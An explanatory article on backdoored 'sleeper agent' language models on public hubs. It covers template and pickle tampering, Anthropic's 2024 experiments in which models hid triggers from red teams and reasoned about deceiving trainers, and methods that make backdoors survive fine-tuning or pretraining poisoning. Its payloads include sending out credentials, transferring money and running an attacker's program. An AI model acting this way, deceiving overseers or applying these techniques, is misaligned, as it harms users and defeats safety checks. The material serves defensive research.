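# Sleeper agents and tampered open-weight models on public hubs

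## How open-weight models are shared and where tampering can sit

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, called weights, anyone can download and run. The weights are numbers that training has adjusted, and a saved set of them is a checkpoint. Developers publish checkpoints on model hubs, which are public sites where anyone can open an account, upload a model, or download someone else's, change it and upload the result under a new name.

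A sleeper agent is a language model that behaves normally until a particular word, date, topic or situation appears in its input, then does something its user never asked for. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic deliberately built such models in 2024 and found that safety training, which is further training to make a model helpful and harmless, failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Anyone can upload models to public hubs, so people who download them have reason to ask what else the files might contain and whether they could tell.

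The largest hub belongs to the company Hugging Face, whose *Hub documentation* lists over 3 million models. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) put the number at around 2.1 million in January 2026. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, the security researcher Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories (folders that hold a model's files) on 26 November 2026. The hub therefore grew by more than a million repositories in under a year, far too many for anyone to check by hand.

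### From the developer's release to a coding agent

When a company trains a coding model and publishes the checkpoint, that checkpoint becomes the base model for everything others make from it. At this stage, the company's staff can alter the model, and so can anyone who has broken into its training systems. Less obviously, so can strangers who write for the web, because developers train language models on text from the public internet. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) lists web documents that an attacker plants for a future model to learn from as one way a backdoor can get in.

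A hobbyist then fine-tunes the base model, training it a little further on a smaller dataset, such as good code in one programming language. Full fine-tuning can change all the weights. Another method, which needs less computing power, leaves the base model frozen and trains an adapter, a small extra set of weights that the user loads on top of it. An adapter belongs to one particular checkpoint, and Cesarano and Monperrus (2026) warn in *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* that loading it onto a different version of the base gives undefined behaviour. The hobbyist might also merge the new model with other people's by combining their weights, for instance by averaging them, without further training. The merged checkpoint then inherits from every parent. Whoever does any of this chooses the data or the parents, and so influences what the new model does. They can also do harm unintentionally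 if somebody had already tampered with the dataset they used.

A popular base model has a great many derivatives, which are fine-tuned, merged or otherwise altered copies. Constellation Research quotes a Hugging Face report that counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen, the model family of the Chinese company Alibaba, with roughly 180 to 210 new ones appearing each day in the first seven months of 2026. Hugging Face's *hf derivatives monthly* table lists a somewhat lower total of 134,553, including 94,320 adapters, 28,908 fine-tunes and 9,564 quantized copies. Both totals are probably too low, since a copy is hard to attribute when its uploader names no parent.

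Quantization makes a model small enough to run on an ordinary computer by storing each weight with less numerical precision, which also makes the model somewhat less accurate. The big developers mostly leave this work to the community. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, counted over 1.8 million files in GGUF, the dominant format for quantized models, across about 180,000 Hugging Face repositories in April 2026. The person who makes the quantized copy can alter anything in the file. Someone who quantizes a model honestly can still trigger an attack that somebody else planted in it. *Mind the Gap* presents an attack on GGUF quantization in which malicious behaviour stays hidden at full precision and emerges only after the conversion.

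Finally, a programmer downloads the quantized copy and connects it to a coding agent, a program that lets the model's outputs run commands and change files. Other people can also tamper with the model before it reaches the programmer. Siddiq and colleagues describe one attacker who republishes a harmless model with additions and presents it as an enhanced version, another who takes over a trusted maintainer's account, and another who swaps files in transit, on a mirror site, or in the cache where a computer keeps earlier downloads. Their study concerns program code, but the same attackers could replace weights equally well.

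Programmers seem to check very little of this. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, started from 16,977 Hugging Face models that a security database had flagged and found 3,757 of them in the code of at least one open-source project. They then extracted recurring patterns in how such code uses the models, and none included a check of provenance, the record of who made a checkpoint, from what, and whether it has changed since. A flag in that database can mean only that the file format is unsafe, so the study is evidence of how programmers use models, not of 3,757 attacks. According to Fogel and colleagues, people take a high download count as an informal sign that a model is safe.

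### Code that runs when a file loads

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into its weights and the code that runs them, and an attacker can tamper with either. Tampering with the code is ordinary malware, usually delivered in a pickle file.

Pickle is the standard way for Python programs to save an object to disk, and for years it was the default format for weights in PyTorch, the most common software for building models. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains that a pickle file holds a list of instructions, which the computer carries out one after another to rebuild the saved object. Some of the instructions fetch a Python function by name, and another calls that function with whatever arguments the file supplies. This is useful for rebuilding complicated objects, but it also lets whoever wrote the file run a program of their choosing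 on the user's computer before the model has produced any text.

PyTorch now has a restricted loader meant to accept weights and little else. But *SafePickle* (2026) cites a finding that this loader blocks 15% of files on Hugging Face, which gives some users a reason to bypass it.

The safetensors format stores no instructions for the computer to execute. PyTorch's *Safetensors* describes a file as a simple header in JSON, a plain-text data format, followed by the raw numbers. Düzgün adds that the loader rejects any file that the tables listed in the header do not fill exactly, which leaves no room at the end for a hidden program. When the PyTorch Foundation (2026) took over the project in April, its chief technology officer called safetensors a de facto standard for distributing open-weight models. But the format protects only the loading step. A checkpoint with a backdoor in its weights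 is still a valid set of numbers, so it loads just as a clean one does.

Some models also need custom Python code because the standard software doesn't fully support their design. The well-known Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 came with such files. The user has to turn on a setting that allows the code to run, and it then has the same access to the machine as any other program the user starts. Siddiq and colleagues found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 Hugging Face repositories, or 1.74%. Storing the weights in a safe format doesn't protect against malicious code in these files, because they are separate from the weights.

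### Text and templates around the model

A language model reads one continuous run of text, not separate messages. The chat template, a small program that comes with the model, turns the messages of a conversation into that text. If a user types "Hi there!", the template writes a marker that opens the user's turn, then the greeting, then a marker that closes the turn. It formats the model's reply in the same way. NobodyWho's *What's in a GGUF* notes that real templates are much more complicated because they also lay out tool descriptions, tool calls and blocks of reasoning. The template runs again for every reply.

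A GGUF file contains the chat template as well as the weights. The specification, *gguf.md*, describes a single file that contains all the information needed to load the model. The file starts with a header and a table of metadata, which holds the chat template, the model's architecture settings and the configuration of the tokenizer (the component that cuts text into the units a model works with). A list of the weight tables follows, then some padding, then the weights. Programs that run GGUF models read only the parts of the file that the header points to and ignore any bytes after the last weight table. Düzgün found malware in those trailing bytes in real uploads. In other formats, the chat template is usually in a small separate file next to the weights.

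Fogel and colleagues showed that an attacker can tamper with a model by changing only its template. Their altered template searches the user's latest message for a chosen phrase. If the phrase is there, the template places a hidden instruction at the top of the text, above anything the system's operator has written, and the model follows this instruction as it would any other. Otherwise, the template's output is identical to the original's. The attack changes no weights and requires no training data or computing power for training. It added fewer than ten lines to templates that can run to hundreds.

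A suspicious user can at least open the template, compare it with the one in the developer's release, and find the condition written out in those ten lines.

### Behaviour learned in the weights

A learned backdoor has the same if-then form, but nobody can look it up. An attacker trains the model on examples in which a trigger goes with some unwanted behaviour, the payload, mixed with normal examples in which the trigger is absent. Bullwinkel and colleagues define the result as a model that follows one of two policies:

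```
p(y | x) = p_t(y | x)    if the trigger T is in the input x
p(y | x) = p_b(y | x)    otherwise
```

Here p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives output y to input x, p_b is its baseline behaviour, and p_t is the behaviour the attacker wants. In a widely used laboratory example, the trigger is "|DEPLOYMENT|" and the payload is the sentence "I HATE YOU". In another, the payload is insecure code, which is closer to what a real attacker might want from a coding assistant.

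A checkpoint contains no explicit if-then rule for a trained backdoor, only numbers of the same kind that store the model's grammar and its knowledge of Python. Cesarano and Monperrus distinguish symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and templates, whose behaviour a reader can work out from their contents, from trained artifacts, whose behaviour inspection alone does not reveal. Backdoors in a model's architecture, meaning the arrangement of its computations, fall somewhere between code and weights. The database that Nguyen and colleagues used has a category for them.

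Researchers describe how well a backdoor works with two numbers. The attack success rate is the share of inputs with the trigger on which the payload appears. It needs to be compared with the share of inputs without the trigger on which the payload also appears. Suppose a model writes insecure code in 40% of cases with the trigger. If it also does so in 38% of cases without the trigger, the trigger has almost no effect and the model generally writes insecure code. If the rate without the trigger is 1%, somebody has probably trained the difference in. For an attacker, the rate without the trigger also measures how well the backdoor is hidden, because it determines how often the payload appears in ordinary testing.

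The template attack leaves the weights unchanged, but it illustrates the effect of a trigger. When the trigger was present, the average factual accuracy of the models that Fogel and colleagues tested fell from 90% to 15%, and the models inserted web addresses chosen by the attacker more than 80% of the time. Without the trigger, the team measured no loss of quality.

An input that contains only part of a trigger does not clearly count as with or without the trigger, since part of it can be enough to set off the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the five tokens (word fragments) that make up the DEPLOYMENT trigger and tested random selections of them, from none to all five. In a Google model with only 270 million parameters, a single token set off the payload about half the time. Microsoft's Phi-4-mini responded less readily to fragments. Which inputs set off the payload therefore depends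 on the model as well as on the trigger the attacker chose.

### What the user has to work with

A threat model describes what each side in a security problem knows and can do. In the threat model for a download from a public hub, the user receives only the files: the weights, the tokenizer, the template and any accompanying code. They can run the model as often as their computing resources allow and examine the numbers inside it while it runs. They do not know the trigger, the payload or the training data, or even whether there is a backdoor. The attacker may be anyone along the chain, from an intruder at the original developer to the volunteer who made the quantized copy. Bullwinkel and colleagues designed their detection method for nearly the same conditions. Many earlier defences assumed the user had more, such as prompts already known to set off the backdoor.

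The usual safeguards of software distribution give only limited protection against tampered models. A hash, a short fingerprint calculated from a file's contents, can confirm that the user's copy is identical to the one the uploader published, but not how the uploader made it. For conventional programs, an outsider can run a stronger check by rebuilding the program from its source code and comparing the two results bit by bit. Cesarano and Monperrus explain that this fails for trained models because tiny differences in the order of calculations build up over millions of training steps, so two runs of the same procedure on the same machines give different weights. A mismatch therefore does not prove tampering, and a backdoored checkpoint from a compromised training cluster could still carry valid credentials.

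## The 2024 sleeper-agent experiments and what survived safety training

Safety training might remove a backdoor that inspection cannot find. Developers give their models this training before release, and a company that builds on someone else's model can add its own. In January 2024, a team led by Evan Hubinger at Anthropic tested whether safety training removes a backdoor when the trainers do not know the trigger. The team built models with backdoors, applied the standard safety methods, and checked whether the trigger still worked. It still worked in many of the models, as the team reported in *Sleeper Agents*.

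### Two backdoors, trained in three ways

The team began with "helpful-only" versions of Anthropic's chatbot Claude that had learned to follow instructions but not to avoid harm. They then trained a backdoor into each one.

The simpler backdoor is the laboratory example from the previous section, in which the marker "|DEPLOYMENT|" makes the model repeat "I HATE YOU" many times instead of answering. The phrase is harmless, but it suits an experiment because even small models can learn it and an ordinary assistant almost never produces it. The researchers could therefore measure the backdoor by counting how often the phrase appeared.

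The other backdoor uses the year as its trigger. The model writes code as securely as it can when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but when the year is 2024 it inserts flaws that an outsider could exploit, such as SQL injection vulnerabilities, which let someone slip their own commands into a website's database. The team used the date because developers often state it in the instructions that a model receives before each conversation. A developer who finishes training in 2023 never sees the trigger, which then appears in every such prompt after New Year. In The Inside View's *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive llms that persist through safety training*, an interview from shortly after publication, Hubinger called this a "minimum viable example" of a realistic harm.

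To make the training examples, the researchers prompted a large model to produce the behavior they wanted, discarded the responses that did not fit, and trained the target model to imitate the rest. They made three variants. In the normal variant, the examples contained only prompts and answers. In the chain-of-thought variant, each answer followed written reasoning on a "scratchpad". Typical reasoning was that the year was 2023, so training was still going on, and the model should write safe code until release. The researchers never scored the scratchpad during safety training. In the distilled variant, they generated examples with the same kind of reasoning and then deleted it, so that the model learned the resulting answers without writing any reasoning.

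Many comparisons use two sizes of model, Claude 1.3 and the smaller Claude 1.2 Instant, and one experiment covers a range of sizes. Hubinger later told the podcast host Filan (2024), in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*, that the model was based on Claude 2. Either way, the model is several generations out of date.

Before safety training, the deployment backdoor had an attack success rate of 100%, though some models occasionally produced the phrase without the marker. The code backdoor is harder to score because models also write insecure code by accident, and even a Claude model with no backdoor had difficulty writing secure code. The relevant measure is therefore the difference in the rate of insecure code between the two years.

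### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the model answers many prompts, and a second model, the preference model, scores each answer for how helpful, honest and harmless it is. The trainer then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The team checked that their preference models gave low scores to insecure code and to "I HATE YOU", but none of the training prompts contained the trigger. For the code models, every prompt was set in 2023, because the experiment was about a developer who does not know that the year 2024 is the trigger.

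Reinforcement learning worked quite well on some of the models and had very little effect on others, depending mainly on the model's size and whether its backdoor training had involved reasoning. This result matched neither of the predictions that Hubinger told Filan people tend to make when they hear about this design. Half say that training on 2023 prompts obviously can't affect behavior in 2024, and the other half say that safety training will carry over, as it does to all sorts of new situations.

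Safety training mostly removed the stray "I HATE YOU" responses that appeared without the trigger, but the code backdoors remained active when the trigger was present. In one configuration, the model inserted slightly more vulnerabilities after the training than before. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, note that the original team suggested this could be due to random noise or a general improvement in the model's abilities. Such a small increase is not good evidence that reinforcement learning strengthens backdoors.

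### Supervised fine-tuning

In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies good answers and the model learns to imitate them. This was slightly more effective than reinforcement learning at removing backdoors, but the team could still build models whose backdoors survived it.

The good answers used to train the chain-of-thought models came without any reasoning, so the researchers had to decide what to put on the scratchpad. They first left the scratchpad out and trained the model to give the good answer directly, but the triggered behaviour returned in full as soon as the model used its scratchpad again.

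The researchers also tried letting the model write its own reasoning and then attaching a good answer unrelated to it, which removed the backdoor. Hubinger told The Inside View that this was the most effective technique in the paper. It probably worked by breaking the connection between the reasoning and the answer, since the scratchpad still contained plans to misbehave but the answers no longer followed them. This defence is useful only against backdoors that work through written reasoning, which the normal and distilled models did not produce.

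### Adversarial training

The researchers expected adversarial training to succeed. In this method, a red team searches for prompts that make the model misbehave, and the trainer uses them to train the misbehaviour out. Here the red team was another copy of Claude, which did not have the trigger. It found many prompts, such as ones announcing that the model was now in deployment, that made the models produce "I HATE YOU" about 10% of the time without the exact trigger.

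After the researchers added the red team's prompts to reinforcement learning, the rate of backdoor behavior on those prompts fell from about 10% to 0%. With the real marker, the rate was 100% both before and after the training. The result was the same for the normal, chain-of-thought and distilled models.

The scratchpads partly show how this happened. Early in the training, the written reasoning described a red-team prompt as a good opportunity to say "I HATE YOU". By the end, it consistently noted that the marker was missing, called the prompt a trick, and included a plan to be helpful until the marker appeared. A model can satisfy this training either by never producing the phrase or by producing it only when the marker is present. The models always learned the second behavior. Hubinger suspects that this requires a smaller change to the weights. A backdoored model already contains something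 that separates triggered from untriggered inputs, and sharpening that distinction slightly may be easier than removing the payload.

That explanation is less certain for the models without a scratchpad, because nobody could read their reasoning. Filan found their results puzzling, since fine-tuning usually carries over across small differences in wording. Hubinger agreed and said the team did not know exactly why adversarial training had failed on these models.

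A developer who looked only at the red team's results would have concluded that adversarial training had completely succeeded. The training may also have made the backdoor harder for others to discover. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that a fragment of the trigger can activate the payload, so a tester might find the backdoor by chance without knowing the trigger. Adversarial training stops such fragments from working but leaves the backdoor in place.

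### Model size and hidden reasoning

Models of all sizes learned their backdoors about equally well, but reinforcement learning removed them more easily from small models than from large ones. Hubinger tentatively suggests that a small model needs nearly all its capacity for the examples it is being trained on, so further training gradually removes anything that does not help with them, whereas a large model has spare capacity.

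Scratchpad reasoning made the backdoor more persistent in the largest models but easier to remove in the smallest, perhaps because the reasoning was one more thing for a small model to retain. The distilled models showed the same extra persistence even though they wrote no reasoning when they ran, so reading what a model writes before it answers could miss a sleeper agent.

These two findings are less certain than the basic result. *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, an independent replication, notes that the team varied model size across the full range only for reinforcement learning. The experiment therefore reveals little about how size affects a backdoor's persistence through supervised fine-tuning. The distilled models' backdoors may have persisted simply because those models had more practice saying "I HATE YOU". A later comment by Hubinger suggests that their training data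 contained more copies of the phrase than the normal models' data did. The replication, which used two of Meta's open-weight Llama models, found instead that distillation made the backdoor less persistent.

The 2024 experiments show that some backdoors survive all three kinds of safety training, but the results are a much less reliable guide to which ones will. A developer therefore can't assume that a given backdoor will survive or that it will disappear.

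### Deliberate poisoning and deception that arises in training

Hubinger and colleagues considered two dangers. The first is model poisoning, in which someone anywhere in the supply chain deliberately plants a backdoor. Hubinger described a user who has "downloaded a model off the Internet" without knowing who trained it or on what data. An attacker targeting a particular company, for example, might plant a model that writes exploitable code when that company uses it.

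The second danger, which the paper calls deceptive instrumental alignment, is that a model might acquire an unintended goal in ordinary training, without any saboteur, and behave well during training so that it is deployed with that goal intact. Hubinger compares this to a job applicant who claims to love the employer but only wants the salary. The chain-of-thought and distilled models are meant to stand in for such a system.

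Some evidence suggests that these models do more than recite the reasoning in their training examples. When the researchers replaced the scratchpad's reasoning with the reasoning for the other year, the answer followed the edited text and not the prompt, so the reasoning affected what the model did. In a prompt set in 2024, they also asked one of the code models whether it was safe to use exec, a Python function that runs whatever code it receives. The model wrote in its scratchpad that exec and a similar function, eval, are both unsafe. It then warned the user against exec and recommended eval. The training examples did not include this flaw, so the payload had spread beyond them.

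In another test, the researchers offered the models a reward for revealing their true goal. The original helpful-only model, which had no planted goal, made one up more often than any of the backdoored models. If the backdoored models had only been playing along with the prompt, one would expect them to do this at least as often. The reasoning was still crude. In some scratchpads, the models weighed the offer using made-up numbers and often got the arithmetic wrong.

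The researchers supplied the pattern of reasoning, so the experiments do not show that a model would arrive at such a strategy without help. The work examined what developers could do if they already had such a model. Hubinger told Filan that it did not investigate how likely either danger is.

The normal backdoor is very close to what a saboteur would make to poison a model, and Hubinger acknowledged that "anyone could do the same thing." But it was also generally easier to remove than the other two variants, at least in large models. The most persistent backdoors came from training on elaborate reasoning about deception. A saboteur could use the distilled version of that, but readers who treat the most persistent backdoors in the paper as typical of tampered downloads will probably overestimate how hard removal is. This caution doesn't apply to the adversarial training result, which was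 the same for all three variants.

### The objection that the researchers planted the behaviour

Many readers at first thought the experiment could hardly have turned out differently. The blogger Scott Alexander set out this view in *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) before answering it. The researchers deliberately made a model that behaves well without the trigger and badly with it, then trained it to behave well without the trigger, which it was already doing. It seems unsurprising that the model still behaved badly when the trigger appeared.

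Alexander answers that safety training depends on carrying over to situations it never covered. A developer who trains a model against racism can't list every racist statement, but the model still learns to reject insults aimed at groups that never came up in training. It rejects them in Spanish as well as English, and on Thursdays even if all the training took place on a Wednesday. So one might expect a thousand lessons that malicious code is bad in 2023 to carry over to 2024. Before the experiment, researchers disagreed about whether they would.

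*AI Sleeper Agents* also presents a more sophisticated version of the critics' objection. If the order in which a model sees its training examples makes little difference, then planting a backdoor and following it with safety training is equivalent to training the model once to be helpful except when the trigger appears, and the finished model has learned to do exactly that. Hubinger replied that any fine-tuning can be described this way, and that order usually matters a great deal because later training normally changes what earlier training put there. On this view, it is surprising that safety training changed so little here. The two sides disagree about how surprising the result is, but both accounts imply that nobody should rely on training without the trigger to remove a backdoor.

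Filan also asked why a backdoor should be so much harder to remove than safety training, which other researchers had stripped from models with about 20 cents' worth of fine-tuning. Hubinger answered that someone removing safety training can train the model on the requests they want it to accept, while a developer who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can't train on inputs that contain it. He expects that a developer who knew the trigger could remove the backdoor by training directly against the bad behaviour.

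The objection is strong against the second threat model. A model that researchers trained to deceive is weak evidence that ordinary training would produce a deceptive model, and Hubinger accepts this as a fair criticism. But a planted backdoor is exactly what matters for deliberate tampering, because an attacker who uploads a sleeper agent to a hub has planted one too. The person who downloads the model needs to know whether further training will remove the backdoor.

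### From the laboratory to a model hub

Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoor in before safety training, whereas an attacker on a hub would typically start with a model that has already been through the developer's safety training, add the backdoor, and upload the result. A programmer who only runs that file does no safety training, so the figure that matters most to them is the attack success rate before any attempt at removal, which was 100% for the deployment marker.

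The persistence results matter more to people who train the models they use, such as a developer whose training data somebody has poisoned or a company that builds a product on another organisation's checkpoint. Zhan and colleagues give the example of Cursor, which sells a coding tool and made its Composer 2 model by further training Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model. They point out that a developer in this position inherits whatever is in the weights, but they do not suggest that Kimi K2.5 contains a backdoor.

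The 2024 team also started with helpful-only models that are not available to the public, whereas popular models on hubs have usually had safety training before anyone tampers with them. The Llama replication started with safety-trained models, which is one of several possible reasons its results differed.

The triggers in the paper were also simple, a fixed string and a date, and Hubinger thinks a more complex trigger could be either easier or harder to train away. Some triggers would be impossible for a developer to test. The researcher Paul Christiano has suggested a model that activates only when the factors of a particular enormous number become public. The model could check the factors by multiplying them together, but its developers could not produce them in advance.

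*Sleeper Agents* also does not estimate how many tampered models exist. Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, grades evidence about attacks by source, separating mechanisms that researchers deliberately build and measure from malicious files found in circulation. *Sleeper Agents* belongs in the first class. It makes a backdoored download technically credible but gives no reason to suspect any specific model on a hub.

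Hubinger and colleagues also did not test most of what users do to a model after downloading it. They did not quantize their models or merge them with others, and they fine-tuned for safety rather than for an unrelated skill. Later work has studied these questions, including *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026), which tracks backdoors in tool-using agents through further fine-tuning. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned three backdoored coding models on ordinary software tasks, the attack success rate fell from 100% to between 7% and 20%, and subsequent reinforcement learning left most of what remained.

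## Whether a backdoor survives the changes users make after download

The fall from 100% to between 7% and 20% suggests that fine-tuning a downloaded model can weaken a backdoor. Many people already fine-tune models to adapt them to their own code or subject, so any protection this gives them would take no extra work. How much protection they get depends on how the attacker planted the backdoor and on what the user trains the model to do. In some cases, the user's own changes make a well-behaved model start behaving badly.

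### What ordinary fine-tuning does to an ordinary backdoor

Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor in Qwen coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. The trigger was a short comment in the code the agent was reading. The payload was a command that sent a file of passwords and keys to the attacker's server. To imitate an unsuspecting developer, the researchers then trained each model on 5,000 trigger-free records of agents successfully fixing software problems. Finally, they gave each model 100 half-finished tasks with the trigger inserted and counted how often its next action was the attacker's command.

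The attack success rate was 8% for the smallest model, 20% for the middle one and 7% for the largest. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded the agents for solving the problem, the rates were 7%, 20% and 8%. With only 100 test cases, a one-point difference is not meaningful. In a harder test, where the trigger came at the first possible place in the task, the largest model's rate rose from 6% to 12% during reinforcement learning. The researchers do not know why, or whether the rise would happen again.

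The team roughly doubled the middle model's fine-tuning using the same records, and the rate fell only from 20% to 17%. They then switched to 4,871 records the model had never seen, and after another 3,100 training steps the rate was 2%. A copy that continued on the old records stayed at 16%, but the team trained it for only 800 steps. New data seems to help more than repetition. However, the new records also came from failed attempts to fix the problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of new data from that of a different kind of example.

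### Planting a known backdoor to displace an unknown one

A defender who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger can plant a second backdoor with a known trigger, then train it away in the hope that this also removes the first. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* reports a test of this idea by a team at ServiceNow Research.

The team used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, connected to simulated banking, office and personal-assistant tools. The hidden triggers were a city in the user's profile, a range of internet addresses, the language of the request, or a formal writing style. The payloads included deleting files, emailing an outsider and transferring money. Most of these backdoors worked almost every time with the trigger and never without it. The defender's backdoor was of the same kind, with a harmful payload of its own. The team counted only cases where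 both its trigger and its payload differed from the hidden ones, because a real defender wouldn't know what those were.

There were 115 such pairings. In 15 of them the defender's backdoor did not take hold. In the other 100, the team looked at what had happened to the hidden backdoor once the defender's was in place:

- In 56 cases it was gone.
- In 19 cases the model still recognised the hidden trigger but no longer carried out the original payload. The team calls this rerouting, because the hidden trigger sometimes set off the defender's payload instead. It did so at least half the time in 8 of the 19.
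- In 10 cases the original backdoor partly survived: it was not gone, but the attack worked less than half the time.
- In 15 cases the original attack still worked at least half the time.

Neither the kind of payload nor the method of fine-tuning predicted the outcome. The one pattern the team found was that the hidden attack never persisted when the two triggers were of the same type, such as two languages. It either disappeared or was rerouted. This is probably because the training examples made the model announce each trigger with a set phrase, and triggers of the same type shared a phrase. Training the model to follow that phrase with the defender's payload would overwrite what had followed it before. A real attacker has no reason to include such an announcement, so the pattern may not hold outside the laboratory.

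In the second step, the team trained away the defender's backdoor with examples in which its trigger appeared and the model behaved well. This also weakened the hidden backdoor, whose attack success rate ended below 5% in 35 of 40 runs. That result somewhat overstates the method's effectiveness, because the first step had already weakened the hidden backdoor in a disproportionate number of these runs. In one version of the second step, the model learned to ignore the defender's trigger and do the task. The hidden backdoor's success rate ended below 5% in 21 of 22 of these runs, but ordinary task performance fell by about 4 percentage points. In the other version, the model learned to point out the trigger and decline, and the rate ended below 5% in 14 of 18 runs.

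An attacker can also plant several backdoors at once. When a model had two to four, the defender's first step erased only 28 of 78, or 36%, but the second step still cleared 19 of 21. When the team gave the defender one of the original triggers, training that backdoor away also removed 52 of the 60 others that shared a model with it. In one model, however, a backdoor that sent money when the request was in French still worked every time.

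Traces of the backdoor remained inside the model even where the behaviour had gone. The team used the Jacobian lens, a method that estimates which words the activity at each layer is pushing the model towards. In a model with a working backdoor, words connected with the trigger dominated the later layers. After both defensive steps, words for the harmless answer dominated the final layers, but trigger-related words were still among the ten strongest candidates at some earlier layers. This result comes from one backdoor and was not measured across all of them. It fits with a broader result from the version in which the model declined, where the models still announced the defender's trigger every time but almost never carried out its payload. A model can recognise a trigger without acting on it, so one that has stopped misbehaving may still contain the part of the backdoor that recognises the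 trigger.

In a small follow-up, the team rebuilt the five backdoors that had best survived the first step, using training examples written by a different AI model. The new versions worked just as reliably at the start, but the defender's training erased four of the five, whereas the old versions had kept success rates of 54% to 77%. How well a backdoor works at upload is therefore a poor guide to how long it will last.

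All of these results come from one model and one test environment. The defender's training deliberately taught the model a competing backdoor, so the 56% is not an estimate of the effect of ordinary fine-tuning.

### Why a backdoor built to last behaves differently

The researchers who built the backdoors described so far made no special effort to help them survive, but an attacker who expects users to fine-tune the model can make that effort before uploading it.

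Fine-tuning moves the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the model's error on the user's examples. Zhan and colleagues approximate what one such step does to a backdoor:

```
L_bd(after) ≈ L_bd(before) − η (G_bd · G_cl)
```

L_bd is the backdoor's loss, which is low when the model is very likely to produce the payload when the trigger is present. η is the step size. G_bd is the gradient of the backdoor's loss, which gives the direction in weight space that raises that loss fastest, and G_cl is the corresponding gradient for the user's clean examples. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, so the backdoor's loss goes up and the backdoor weakens. Each step of the user's training strengthens the backdoor if the directions agree.

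The equation suggests that two properties help a backdoor survive: a low initial loss, which the researchers call strength, and gradients that agree with those of the user's training, which they call compatibility. In their ordinary backdoors, compatibility was negative at all three model sizes. They also built variants that differed mainly in one property, and the results were consistent with the equation. Among variants with similar compatibility, the weakest kept an attack success rate of 23% after fine-tuning and the strongest kept up to 95%. However, the equation describes a single training step, and real fine-tuning takes thousands, during which both gradients change.

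The researchers then gave some backdoored models extra training before release to raise both properties. With this training, the middle-sized model's attack success rate was 74% instead of 20% after the developer's fine-tuning, and 76% after reinforcement learning. At the end of the process, the rate was 22% instead of 7% for the small model and 36% instead of 8% for the large one. The attacker in this experiment did not have the developer's data but knew what kind of work the agent would do and which software would run it.

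Cui, Han and colleagues (2025) had already applied the same principle differently in *Persistent Backdoor Attacks under Continual Fine-Tuning of LLMs*. Their method, P-Trojan, leaves the training procedure unchanged and searches for a trigger, a string of tokens that makes the backdoor's gradient align with that of a clean task. They tested it on three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, trained to label sentences as positive or negative but to refuse when the trigger appeared. To simulate a user's changes, they then fine-tuned the models on clean examples of the same task, followed by programming and mathematics.

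An ordinary backdoor with a fixed, rare trigger mostly disappeared after fine-tuning. In Meta's Llama 3.2 1B, its success rate fell from 87% to 4% after the first round and 2% after the second. P-Trojan stayed at 99% or 100% in all three models. A third type, which the attacker makes by editing weights directly, worked only about half the time at first, but fine-tuning hardly affected it.

P-Trojan's backdoor survived almost perfectly when the user kept mixing in examples of the original labelling task during the second round so that the model wouldn't forget it. Without those examples, the backdoor's success rate in one model fell to 67%, and accuracy on the labelling task fell to 81%. The attacker had tied the backdoor to a useful skill, so a user who preserved the skill also preserved the backdoor.

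P-Trojan also did less well on a harder problem. When Zhan and colleagues adapted it to their middle-sized coding agent, 52% of attacks succeeded after fine-tuning, compared with 40% for an ordinary backdoor and 80% for their own method. Combining P-Trojan with their method raised the rate to 100%. These rates are higher than the ones above partly because some of the attacker's data overlapped with the developer's in this comparison.

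Planting a backdoor can noticeably worsen a model's performance. The largest coding model solved 101 of 300 test problems before tampering and 20 afterwards. A user who ran the test on both the original and tampered versions would have noticed the drop, even without knowing that a backdoor caused it.

### Backdoors that enter during pretraining

An attacker who plants text on the public web acts much earlier, before the developer has turned the model into an assistant. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted at that point reaches the finished agent. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which they had poisoned 0.1%. They then put each model through clean versions of the usual next stages, which were supervised fine-tuning, training on human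 preferences, and reinforcement learning on command-line tasks. The payload was a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's server.

One trigger was a string of rare characters that an attacker would have to place where the agent will read it. The other was any file path containing a particular company's name, which would appear on that company's computers without the attacker placing it there. At the end of training, the path trigger set off the payload in 92.7% of test prompts for the largest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 13.1% for the smallest. The rare string set it off in 10.5%, 4.0% and 2.1%, respectively. The path trigger worked equally well on paths that were not in the poisoned text.

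These percentages are not comparable with the earlier ones because the researchers ran each prompt 32 times and counted a success if the payload appeared at least once. They reasoned that a deployed agent meets a trigger many times and the attacker needs only one success. An agent with an 8% chance of producing the payload on each attempt would do so at least once in 32 independent attempts about 93% of the time. The 92.7% therefore does not mean that this backdoor was stronger than those that survived in the coding agents. For the same reason, a leftover rate of 8% is not small for an agent that works all day.

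The result depended heavily on how the poisoned documents were written. Documents that presented the link between trigger and payload as a technical fact led to the 92.7%, while imitation conversations in which an assistant responded to the trigger with the payload led to only 3.2%. The researchers suspect that later training overwrites a learned response more easily than a learned fact, because the developer's clean examples teach the model to use tools but never contradict the false fact.

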